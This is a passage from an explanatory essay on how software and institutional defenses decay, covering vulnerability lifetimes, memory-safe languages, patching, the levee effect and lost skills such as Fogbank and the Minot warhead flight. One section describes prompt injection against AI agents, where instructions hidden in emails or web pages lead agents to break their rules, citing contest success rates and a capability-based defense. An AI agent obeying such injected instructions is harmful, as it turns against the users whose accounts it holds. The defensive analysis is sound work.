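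In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter gave a more hopeful answer for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, back to the version in which each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already there at the start of that period. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and only 28 in the second, so the supply seemed to be running down, though slowly. Half of those reported took more than two and a half years to surface, and a statistical model suggested that about 40 more were still hidden.

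Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. If fewer experts examined OpenBSD in the later years, reports would have fallen even if the code was no safer. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, but newer programmers did not necessarily write safer code than older ones. The improvement seems to come more from repairing old mistakes than from making fewer new ones.

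In the largest study of how long flaws last, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues collected 5,914 flaws from 11 open-source projects. For most of these, nobody had recorded when the mistake entered the code, so the researchers estimated it from the dates of earlier changes to the code that the repair touched. A single estimate can easily be wrong by two or three years, but a check on 1,171 flaws with known origins showed that the errors mostly cancel out in an average.

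| Project | What it is | Average life of a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium | Basis of the Chrome browser | 2.1 years |
| Firefox | Browser | 3.7 years |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 years |
| OpenSSL | Encryption software | 7.1 years |
| Tcpdump | Network monitoring tool | 8.7 years |
| All flaws in the study | | 4.1 years |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, as radioactive decay does. If τ is the average lifetime, the share of flaws that survive for t years is

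e^(−t/τ)

With τ at 4.1 years, half of the flaws are gone after about 2.8 years.

The flaws that people fixed also got older, by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that they were adding few and working through the last of the old ones. If they had been adding few, the shape of the curve would have changed, with fewer young flaws among those repaired, and it did not.

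### Safer languages in Android

Many of the most dangerous flaws involve memory. Suppose a program reserves space for 80 characters and somebody sends it 100. In C or C++, in which most operating systems are written, a program that doesn't check the length will write the last 20 over whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters well may be able to take control. Memory-safe languages prevent such errors by rejecting the program before it runs or by stopping it when it tries to write outside the reserved space. Java and Kotlin have long done this for apps, and Rust does it for low-level software that needs to be fast.

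Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favor these languages for new code. It left most of the old code in place and changed it mainly to fix bugs. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share didn't fall only because other kinds of flaws became more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reports that the share is below 20% for the first time.

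It may seem odd that this worked when most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is in the exponential curve. If programmers add u flaws a year and each lasts τ years on average, the number in the code settles at

V = uτ

Suppose developers add 100 memory flaws a year, and the mean lifetime of a flaw, τ, is 2.5 years, as Google assumes. The code then holds about 250 flaws. If safer languages cut the new flaws to 10 a year, the total falls toward 25, getting halfway there in about 21 months. In this formula, the total doesn't depend on the amount of old code. By this reasoning, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, or 3.4 times as many with the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

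The formula covers only flaws that somebody eventually finds. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that people had missed. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about one flaw in 700 would last 27 years, so a single case is not surprising, but a large number of twenty-year-old flaws would be surprising, because fewer than one in a hundred should survive that long. The formula probably describes what people could find with the tools they had. Android's switch still prevented many new flaws, but the code it left in place may be more dangerous than the formula implies.

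Android's November 2026 updates still fixed more than 200 flaws, according to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). That total includes every kind of flaw, so it can't be used to confirm or dispute the fall in memory errors.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to search it. But even if they had found only a tenth of its flaws, the C and C++ would still have about 500 times as many per line.

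Rust has a weak point in the sections that programmers mark as "unsafe", where they can bypass some of the checks to control hardware or work with older code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers found memory errors even in the language's core libraries. In some cases, a program with no unsafe sections of its own could trigger them. Such errors seem to be rare, but a flaw in a core library can affect many programs, so somebody has to keep checking the libraries.

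### Code written by AI, and AI agents

AI models now write much of the world's new code, so the security of that code matters more each year. For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to build 392 small server programs, then attacked the ones that worked. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent's code worked in 61% of cases but was both working and secure in only 10.5%. Warning the agents about the likely flaw did not solve the problem. The test was harsh because it used only requests that human programmers had originally handled insecurely. It shows that the agent repeated many of their mistakes, but not that it was worse than people.

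Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies, and their code may well be safer, but a larger volume of code could cancel out the gain. If AI lets a company write three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, the company adds 50% more flaws each year. A model that only does what its user asks will also tend to leave security out, because few people think to request it.

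AI agents, which read email, browse the web and run programs for their users, are new systems to protect. Their characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public contest to attack 22 agents. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

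The success rate is only about 3% per attempt, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and newer agents may resist better. Still, companies gave agents access to people's accounts before anyone had a reliable way to stop this kind of attack.

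### Organizations that patch late

Security updates protect only the organizations that install them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. It cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Some businesses without a policy may still update promptly, perhaps because their computers do it automatically, so the 32% figure probably overstates the problem.

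These companies are not necessarily careless. Breaking into a company has required skilled people at many steps, and there were far more weak companies than skilled criminals, so a small manufacturer could reasonably expect that nobody would bother. If thieves did steal its customers' data, the customers would bear much of the loss. Cheap AI attackers make such a company a likelier target, so a company that was right to do little about security in 2020 may be wrong to do so now, even if nothing about the company has changed.

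Some systems are hard to update even for a careful owner. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI defenses mainly to protect rich organizations and the customers of large technology platforms. He lists industrial controls, older hospital equipment, satellites and home routers among the things these defenses would often not cover. Healey also discusses another expert's comparison of AI attacks to a forest fire that clears away old software, after which a new ecosystem would grow with every vulnerability found and patched. The Android and OpenBSD records make that last part doubtful, because new code brings new flaws unless people change how they write it.

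Power and water companies have another reason to fall behind. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson, a portfolio manager at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that these companies connected their equipment because it was efficient and put off security because its value is hard to see before an attack. He wants operators to find the functions that must never fail and redesign them so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcome. For example, a mechanical valve could release pressure whatever the computer commands. This would turn part of an active defense into a passive one. Steffenson says redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of constant monitoring rises, but he gives no figures, and his laboratory developed some of the methods he recommends.

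### Building behind the levee

Protection can attract new things that need protecting. Geographers call this the levee effect. A levee makes a flood plain look safe, so people build there, and the rare flood that gets through does more damage than earlier floods did.

Suppose a town has $100 million of property on land that floods once in 20 years on average, and each flood destroys all of it. The average loss is $5 million a year. A levee reduces floods to one in 200 years and the average loss to $500,000 a year. If people then build until $1.5 billion of property stands behind the levee, the average loss rises to $7.5 million a year, more than before the levee existed. A single flood would also cost 15 times as much. The town has gained the use of the land, so building there may still be worthwhile, but a lapse in maintenance would now be much more damaging.

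Planners in New Orleans counted on this growth. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, examined the federal levee project that followed Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The Army Corps of Engineers expected 79% of the project's benefits to come from new development and the rest from protecting what was already there. In the following decade, Jefferson Parish added 47,000 homes and Orleans Parish 29,000. Levees and floodwalls failed during Katrina in 2005, and water covered about 80% of the city.

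Not all of the new homes added exposure. The population of New Orleans fell by more than a fifth between 1960 and 2000, so some families were leaving older neighborhoods, and many would have needed a new house somewhere anyway. The levees probably changed where people built more than how much they built. This still did harm, because much of the newly protected land was low.

Encryption may be the closest parallel in computing. It made online banking and shopping safe enough for ordinary people, who then put far more of value online. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords. The flaw had been in released versions for about two years and affected roughly 17% of the websites that used encryption. A comparable flaw in 1995 would have exposed very little. But nobody knows how much people would have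 put online with weaker encryption, so this is more an analogy than a measured levee effect. Steffenson's account of power and water companies also suggests a simpler cause, since they connected their equipment to save money, whether or not it was protected.

Shared protection creates a related danger, because a single fault can affect every organization that relies on it. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment.

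### Why secure designs go unused

Capability-based security is one of the secure designs that engineers have known about since the 1960s. On most computers, a program can open any file its user can open. In a capability system, it can use only what somebody has explicitly given it, so a hijacked photo editor could damage the photo it was editing but could not read the user's email.

Peterson and colleagues think such designs go unused because a new system is of little use without programs, and programmers write for the systems people already have. Small companies also have good reasons to wait, since an unfamiliar design means more training for every new employee, and a young product is more likely to fail for lack of customers than because of an attack. Peterson and colleagues compare such a company to a hiker who only has to outrun the other hikers, not the bear. By the time the company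 is big enough to be a target, it has the resources to manage its insecurity without removing it.

Peterson and colleagues expect a disaster to reinforce this pattern, because in an emergency managers will spend more on recognized "best practices" and avoid anything that looks experimental. The response to the worms of the early 2000s, self-spreading programs that mostly exploited Microsoft's software, partly supports this. Healey cites an estimate that worms cost more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Microsoft responded by halting work on new Windows features for two months while it retrained 8,500 employees in secure design. Healey credits changes like these with making computers less vulnerable in general, but Microsoft improved the existing foundation rather than replacing it.

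As a remedy, Peterson and colleagues propose growing the secure system inside the insecure one, a process they call "genetic takeover," a term borrowed from biology. The new system first works alongside the old one without competing with it, then spreads, and eventually makes it obsolete. Personal computers replaced mainframes this way. They also point to earthquake codes, which let owners keep an unsafe building but require them to strengthen it gradually as they renovate.

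Android is good evidence that this can work. Google put a lot of effort into making Rust work smoothly with the older languages, so a programmer could add a safe component without rewriting the code around it. Programmers also had a reason to switch apart from security, because Rust saved them time. According to Vander Stoep, engineers had to withdraw medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and reviewing Rust code took about 25% less time.

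Android had an unusually easy path, though, because one company decides how most of its core code is written and has the money to retrain its engineers. Rust also solves a narrower problem than the one Peterson and colleagues have in mind. A program with no memory errors can still have far more access than it needs.

AI agents may offer another chance to adopt capabilities. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses them to restrict what an agent can do with information from untrusted sources. The protected agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. A company choosing between the two would see the seven-point drop at once and the benefit only after an attack, which is a familiar disadvantage. But agents are so new that the number of insecure ones already in use is still fairly small.

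Old code may also become easier to replace. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how a Google team used AI to translate giflib, an old image-processing library, from C into Rust. The new version ran about as fast as the original, but people still had to oversee the translation. If this works for larger programs, defenders will be able to replace old code without spending years rewriting it by hand.

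### Laws that require secure products

Earthquake codes work partly because they are compulsory. Owners can take a long time to renovate, so in 1981 Los Angeles ordered the owners of about 8,000 old brick buildings to strengthen or demolish them. Until recently, there were almost no comparable requirements for software.

Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024. Such a rule, widely enforced, would have stopped most of Mirai's spread. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, set them up securely by default and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so manufacturers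 bear more of the cost of insecure products.

The Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 11, 2026. Its main requirements apply from December 11, 2027, so nobody can yet say whether they work. Even then, a product can meet the ban on known flaws while containing many undiscovered ones, and the Act doesn't require memory-safe languages or capabilities. Manufacturers may assess their own compliance for most products. Cars and medical devices fall under separate rules.

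Like an earthquake code, the Act mostly exempts what already exists. Products on the market before the 2027 date have to meet the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them. How quickly compliant products become the norm therefore depends on how long the old ones last. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, half of the old ones will still be in use about seven years later, in late 2034. For industrial equipment replaced at 5% a year, the halfway point would come in 2041.

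New products that arrive protected can still become unprotected as they age. The Act calls for longer support where people will use a product for longer, but the manufacturer sets the period, and a heating controller can outlast both its updates and the company that made it.

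## How institutions lose the skill to defend

When the company that made a heating controller closes, its engineers take other jobs, and anyone who later wants to repair the software has to work out what those engineers knew. An organization that stays open and keeps its budget can also lose its skills, records and habits. This loss is called institutional forgetting.

Loss of skill often accompanies budget cuts, but it can be distinguished from a lack of money once funding returns. Bioko brought malaria back under control within months of regaining its funding, so the island had mainly lacked money. An organization that still can't do the work for years after its budget is restored has lost the skill.

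### What an organization can forget

Staff turnover is the most obvious cause. If 15% of a team leaves each year, 44% of the original members remain after five years and 9% after fifteen. This does little harm if newcomers learn from the people they replace, but they can only do so if the two groups overlap while the work is going on.

Some of what defenders need to learn is not in any manual. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, uses the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words, and perhaps can't, such as a welder's sense of when a joint is sound. *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016) describes the same problem in software, where programmers lose a project's context once work on it stops, and documentation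 can't capture all of it.

Procedures also decay when nobody uses them. A hospital may have an excellent plan for opening an isolation ward, but after ten years without an outbreak, a supplier may have closed, the ventilation may have changed, and the nurses may never have put on the protective suits.

People can even keep following a rule after forgetting the reason for it. From 1795 the British navy gave sailors lemon juice, which nearly ended scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C. Nobody yet knew about vitamins, and many doctors credited the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from British colonies, which were just as sour but only about a quarter as effective against scurvy. Steamships had shortened voyages by then, so few sailors went without fresh food long enough to fall ill. The navy kept buying juice, and the mistake had little visible effect until scurvy broke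 out on an Arctic expedition in 1875–76.

### How fast experience fades

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured forgetting in a factory by studying how much labor Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. Aircraft factories usually need less labor per plane as they build more planes. Lockheed did too at first, but when orders fell in the mid-1970s and production slowed, each plane began to take more labor.

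The standard learning curve can't explain this, because it measures experience by the total number of planes built so far, and that total never falls. Benkard therefore let experience fade:

E(t+1) = δE(t) + q(t)

Here E is the stock of experience, q is the number of planes built in the period, and δ is the share of old experience that survives to the next period. He estimated that about 61% survives each year, so about 8% (0.61⁵) would be left after five years without production.

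We can convert this into labor using an old rule of thumb from the aircraft industry that each doubling of experience cuts the labor per plane by 20%. The last column below depends on that rule, which is not Benkard's estimate.

| Years without production | Experience left | Labor for the next plane, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 8% | 2.2 times |
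| 10 | 0.7% | 4.9 times |

Experience can also fade when production slows without stopping. At a steady rate of production q, the stock of experience settles at q / (1 − δ), or about 2.6 years' worth of output. If output halves, experience eventually halves too. An outbreak team that gets better at prevention has the same problem, because it gets less practice at responding.

Lockheed never stopped for five years, so the 8% is an extrapolation. The real loss might level off, since the drawings and tools would still exist. Lockheed also laid off and moved many workers in those years, and an organization with stable staff would probably lose skill more slowly. On the other hand, factory managers can see labor costs rise every month, while managers of a defense that nobody has to use get no such signal and may not know how much skill their organization has lost.

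Benkard also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next. If defensive skill works the same way, a health department that is well practiced at responding to influenza may still have a lot to learn when a coronavirus arrives.

### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry to deter attacks. Outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a program to extend the W76's life by decades, which required making Fogbank again.

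GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone with experience of the process had retired or left, and the production plant was gone except for a small pilot facility.

The NNSA knew this was one of the program's biggest risks and planned three precautions. It would open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot facility in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility on the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. A dispute over safety rules added to the delay. Work at the pilot facility stopped for a time because the agency moved its money to other warheads.

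The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Computer models were also not yet good enough to show that a new material would work, and the Navy preferred one that had worked in nuclear tests. But the agency's review of an earlier warhead program had already warned against relying on past success.

In March 2007, the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort to fix them in time failed. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the new Fogbank was too pure. Staff had reconstructed the old process from records, but the old material had contained an impurity that the warhead needed to work properly. The original workers apparently did not know the impurity mattered, so even a complete record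 of what they knew might not have mentioned it.

The NNSA revised the process and finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready. That is only about 2% of the program's estimated $3 billion cost. GAO blames management as well as lost knowledge, because the NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. The NNSA, in an account carried by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls such difficulties normal for a complex material and describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

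So the skill was recoverable, but recovering it took some of the world's best-equipped laboratories about eight years. The Navy could wait because it still had the old warheads. The same delay would be far more serious for a country that needed to restart a vaccine plant during a pandemic.

Institutions don't always lose a skill when a plant closes. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado once made the plutonium cores of American warheads, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses the plant's detailed production records. Frank Gibbs, who worked at the plant until it closed in 2005, joined the leadership at Los Alamos in 2018 and called his experience of making cores at Rocky Flats "key".

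### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody at either base knew were on board. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases and had meant to remove the warheads first.

The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board advisory panel, traces the mistake to a change of plan. The bomber was to carry two racks of six missiles each. Staff at Minot decided to replace one rack with another whose parts would expire sooner. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews collected the original rack, which still had its warheads. Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside, and Minot kept both in the same storage facility.

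The crew that opened the storage facility, the tow crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew should all have checked the missiles before takeoff, but none of them followed their procedures properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer on the flight crew inspected only one of the two racks, the harmless one. The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

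If four checks each independently missed one armed missile in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all of them. But the checks at Minot were not independent, because every crew believed the missiles were unarmed and so had the same reason not to look closely.

The routines had also been eroding for years. Crews were supposed to complete a check of about 45 minutes at the storage facility before doing anything else, but they had begun connecting the trailer to the tow vehicle during the check. Staff had once marked unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones. By 2007 they used a single sheet of paper, and the Defense Science Board could find no written directive that specified the markings. Crews had stopped signing for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, and some did not think that "verify" on a checklist required a physical check.

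These changes followed a long decline in attention after the Cold War. The Air Force took its bombers off daily nuclear alert in 1991. The next year it closed Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and missiles, and divided the work among commands that mostly did other things. In 1990 the headquarters staff who worked mainly on nuclear weapons included generals and senior civilians, but by 2007 most were colonels or mid-level officials. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and the course for new B-52 crews included no nuclear training flights. Most of those who handled the bombers' nuclear weapons had never experienced an alert. One experienced commander told the board that the nuclear mission was all about procedures, while the conventional mission was about operational results.

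In 1995 an earlier panel found the bomber units proud and highly competent, but warned that their experience would not last unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. Reviews in 1998 and 2006 repeated the concern. Senior leaders seemed to welcome each report, but put very few of the recommendations into lasting practice. Inspections gave little warning, since some tested as few as one aircraft. The panel's chair, retired general Larry Welch, later told the Senate that inspections had become too limited to show whether a unit was ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

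Forgetting was only part of the problem. A second official review, by the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, found that resources had eroded along with focus, expertise, readiness and discipline. But the work the crews skipped required few resources, and a few more minutes of looking would have found the warheads.

People also disagreed about the remedy. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that the second review strayed from fixing the handling problems into promoting nuclear weapons. The criticism is fair, because technicians can count warheads carefully whatever they think of nuclear strategy. The Navy's experience suggests that organization mattered more than enthusiasm. The Navy also went through the end of the Cold War, but the office that ran its submarine missiles had kept nearly the same structure and focus since 1957, and the board found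 little decline there.

The Air Force tightened its procedures after the flight. About three and a half years later, Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that a new review had found progress but also serious remaining problems. The review recommended fewer inspections, so the Air Force seems to have gone from checking too little to checking too much.

### Britain's pandemic exercises

Some organizations record lessons but don't act on them. In February 2016, British health officials rehearsed their response to an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice. That October, a much larger exercise called Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, found that the government had learned useful lessons from both exercises but failed to act on many of them.

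Exercise Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons, but by June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, the government had finished work on only eight. Exercise Alice had shown the need to plan for quarantine and self-isolation, which the government had to improvise four years later. One reason for these gaps was that the government had moved officials and money to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

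We can't tell how much difference the missing work would have made. Cygnus assumed that influenza was already widespread, so it tested how Britain would cope with a pandemic more than how it might stop one. Even if the government had acted on every lesson, it would have had little practice at mass testing or contact tracing. The inquiry criticized this narrow focus and concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

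Britain had never turned these lessons into working skills, so strictly speaking it had not forgotten them. The reports existed throughout. But a report can sit in a file while the staff who understood it move on, unless a specific person has to carry out each recommendation by a set date.

### Attackers forget too

If defenders lose skill in quiet years, attackers should as well. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known case for this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which drew on interviews with American weapons designers. They argued that designers rely on published physics and also on judgment, which they acquire by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. If design and testing stopped for long enough, that judgment would die with the people who had it. A later country would then have to reinvent much of the work,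 although people often assume that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the physics is in libraries.

Building the first atomic bombs was harder than some physicists expected. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. After the war, the Soviet Union took four years to test a copy of the American plutonium bomb, even though its spies had obtained a detailed description. Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

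These delays make tacit knowledge look more important than it was, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s also suggests that tacit knowledge matters less than the delays imply. A few young physicists with no weapons experience were asked to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. But they did not have to build it, and Fogbank shows how much can go wrong between a design and a working product.

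Losing the skill to build nuclear weapons could even be a goal of disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make it harder for a country to rebuild its weapons. But the country would also lose people who could recognize a secret weapons program elsewhere.

Software attacks are much easier to preserve. In 2016 the creator of Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, published its code. Other people soon made their own versions, which took far less skill than writing the original. A security update is just as easy to copy, but somebody has to install it on every device. Attack programs also need upkeep, because they go out of date as owners fix the flaws they exploit, but attackers can look for devices that nobody has fixed.

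AI may reduce the advantage that tacit knowledge gives defenders. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked difficult questions about laboratory problems that virologists normally learn to solve through experience. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested laboratory work itself, with 153 novices, and found that those with AI models were no more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks than those with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result may be out of date.

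The same AI assistants can help defenders recover lost skills, although people who rely on them may practice less. AI and written records also preserve instructions better than they preserve habits. The crews at Minot already had a checklist but lacked the habit of following it when they expected to find nothing. Habits matter more to defenders than to attackers, because defense requires many people to follow a routine every day, while an attacker's instructions only have to work once.

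Attackers also choose when to strike. Suppose both sides forget at Benkard's rate and have 8% of their experience left after five quiet years. The attackers can spend the next year practicing in private and wait until they are ready, while the defenders may not discover how much they have forgotten until the attack begins. A small group with a laptop gives much less warning than attackers who need large factories or weapons tests. Those attackers lose much of their advantage because other countries may notice the preparations and have time to practice too.

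## Defenses that have lasted, and what kept them going

Protection doesn't always decay within a few decades. Dutch water boards, the regional bodies that manage dikes and drainage, have existed since the thirteenth century. Finland has kept emergency reserves since the 1950s. The barrier that kept the screwworm, a flesh-eating fly, out of North America held for about 17 years before it failed in 2023.

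| Defense | Threat | Upkeep | Who pays | How people notice a failure | How long it has held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch flood defenses | Storm surges and high rivers | Inspect, repair and raise dikes, operate barriers | Local water taxes and a national fund | Formal assessments and patrols | No major sea flood since 1953 |
| Screwworm barrier in Panama | A fly that eats living animals | Breed and release sterile flies, inspect cattle | Mostly the US government | Traps and infested animals | About 2006 to 2023 |
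| Finnish reserves | War and interrupted imports | Replace aging stock, run exercises | A levy on energy, and companies | Stock checks, or a crisis | Since the 1950s |
| US airline safety | Crashes | Report and fix small failures | Airlines, passengers, government | Incident reports and flight data | Nearly 16 years between major crashes, 2009 to 2025 |

### Dutch dikes

More than half of the Netherlands could flood from the sea or the rivers. In 1953 a storm broke the dikes in the southwest and killed 1,836 people. The water boards already collected their own taxes, and the landowners who helped run them had good reason to care about the dikes. But the country had more than 2,000 boards, many of them too small to pay for major work, and no national law set how strong a dike had to be. Engineers had warned before the Second World War that many dikes were too low.

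After the flood, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how much protection was worth paying for. In a simplified version of his model, raising a dike by x costs kx and cuts the yearly chance of a flood from p₀ to p₀e^(−αx). A flood would destroy property worth V, and planners discount future losses at a yearly rate δ. The total cost is then

kx + p₀e^(−αx)V / δ

which is lowest when the yearly chance of a flood is

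p* = kδ / (αV)

If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the acceptable chance of a flood halves. On parts of the Dutch coast, roughly 70 centimeters of extra height makes a flood ten times less likely, so a dike there should rise by about 21 centimeters to halve the chance. A dike in perfect repair can therefore become inadequate as people build behind it (the levee effect), and rising seas add to the problem.

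The Dutch parliament made dike safety standards law only in 1996. Along the rivers, residents who wanted to save old houses and landscapes had delayed dike work for years. In early 1995, high water forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The dikes held, but the scare ended much of the resistance to the work.

Since 2017, the law has set a separate standard for each of more than 200 stretches of dike, dune and dam. The aim is that by 2050 nobody behind the main defenses has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Each stretch has a warning value, nearly always between a 1 in 300 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of flooding per year. If a water board finds that a dike's chance of flooding is higher than this value, it has to start planning improvements. The legal minimum usually allows about three times the warning value, so the board has time to act before the dike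 no longer meets it.

Many dikes fail their assessments, which take place at least every 12 years. In 2011, about a third of the main defenses did not meet the older standards. Under the stricter current ones, roughly 2,000 of the 3,500 kilometers need strengthening by 2050. A dike that fails its assessment may still withstand a storm that comes once in 1,000 years. But finishing by 2050 would have meant strengthening about 60 kilometers a year from 2017, and work has so far been slower than that. The assessments keep the problem visible, but they don't guarantee that it will be fixed in time.

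Dutch water boards tax the residents and landowners in their areas. When a board strengthens one of the main dikes, the national government pays half the cost, all the boards together pay 40%, and the board doing the work pays 10%. That 10% share gives the board a reason to avoid overspending but little reason to put off the work. The national share comes from the Delta Fund, which sets aside money for water projects many years ahead. Parliament still approves the fund's budget every year, so a determined government could cut it.

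Some of the Dutch system is active, such as the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, a pair of enormous gates that must close when a dangerous surge approaches. Its designers wanted it to fail no more than once in 1,000 closures, but a review in 2006 put the figure at about one in ten. Later improvements brought it to about one in 100. Closing the gates every year as a test keeps the staff in practice but can't measure such odds well, because a barrier that failed one time in ten would still pass ten yearly tests 35% of the time. To find the weakness, engineers had to study how each part could fail.

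### How sterile flies hold back the screwworm

The New World screwworm lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and its larvae eat the surrounding flesh. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in 1935 screwworms killed 180,000 livestock in fewer than half of Texas's counties. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), concluded that ranchers would never control the pest by treating infested animals, and looked for a way to prevent infestations.

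His method works because a female screwworm mates only once. Factories breed flies by the million and sterilize them with radiation, and aircraft drop them over the infested area. When a wild female mates with a sterile male, her eggs don't hatch.

A simple model of the kind Knipling used shows how many flies this takes. Suppose an area has N wild males and as many wild females, and aircraft keep S sterile males there. Without them, the wild population would multiply by λ each generation. If females pick mates at random, only a share N / (N + S) of them will mate with a fertile male, so the next generation is

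N′ = λN² / (N + S)

The population shrinks only if S is greater than (λ − 1)N. If λ is 5, shrinking it takes more than four sterile males for every wild one. The table starts with a million wild males.

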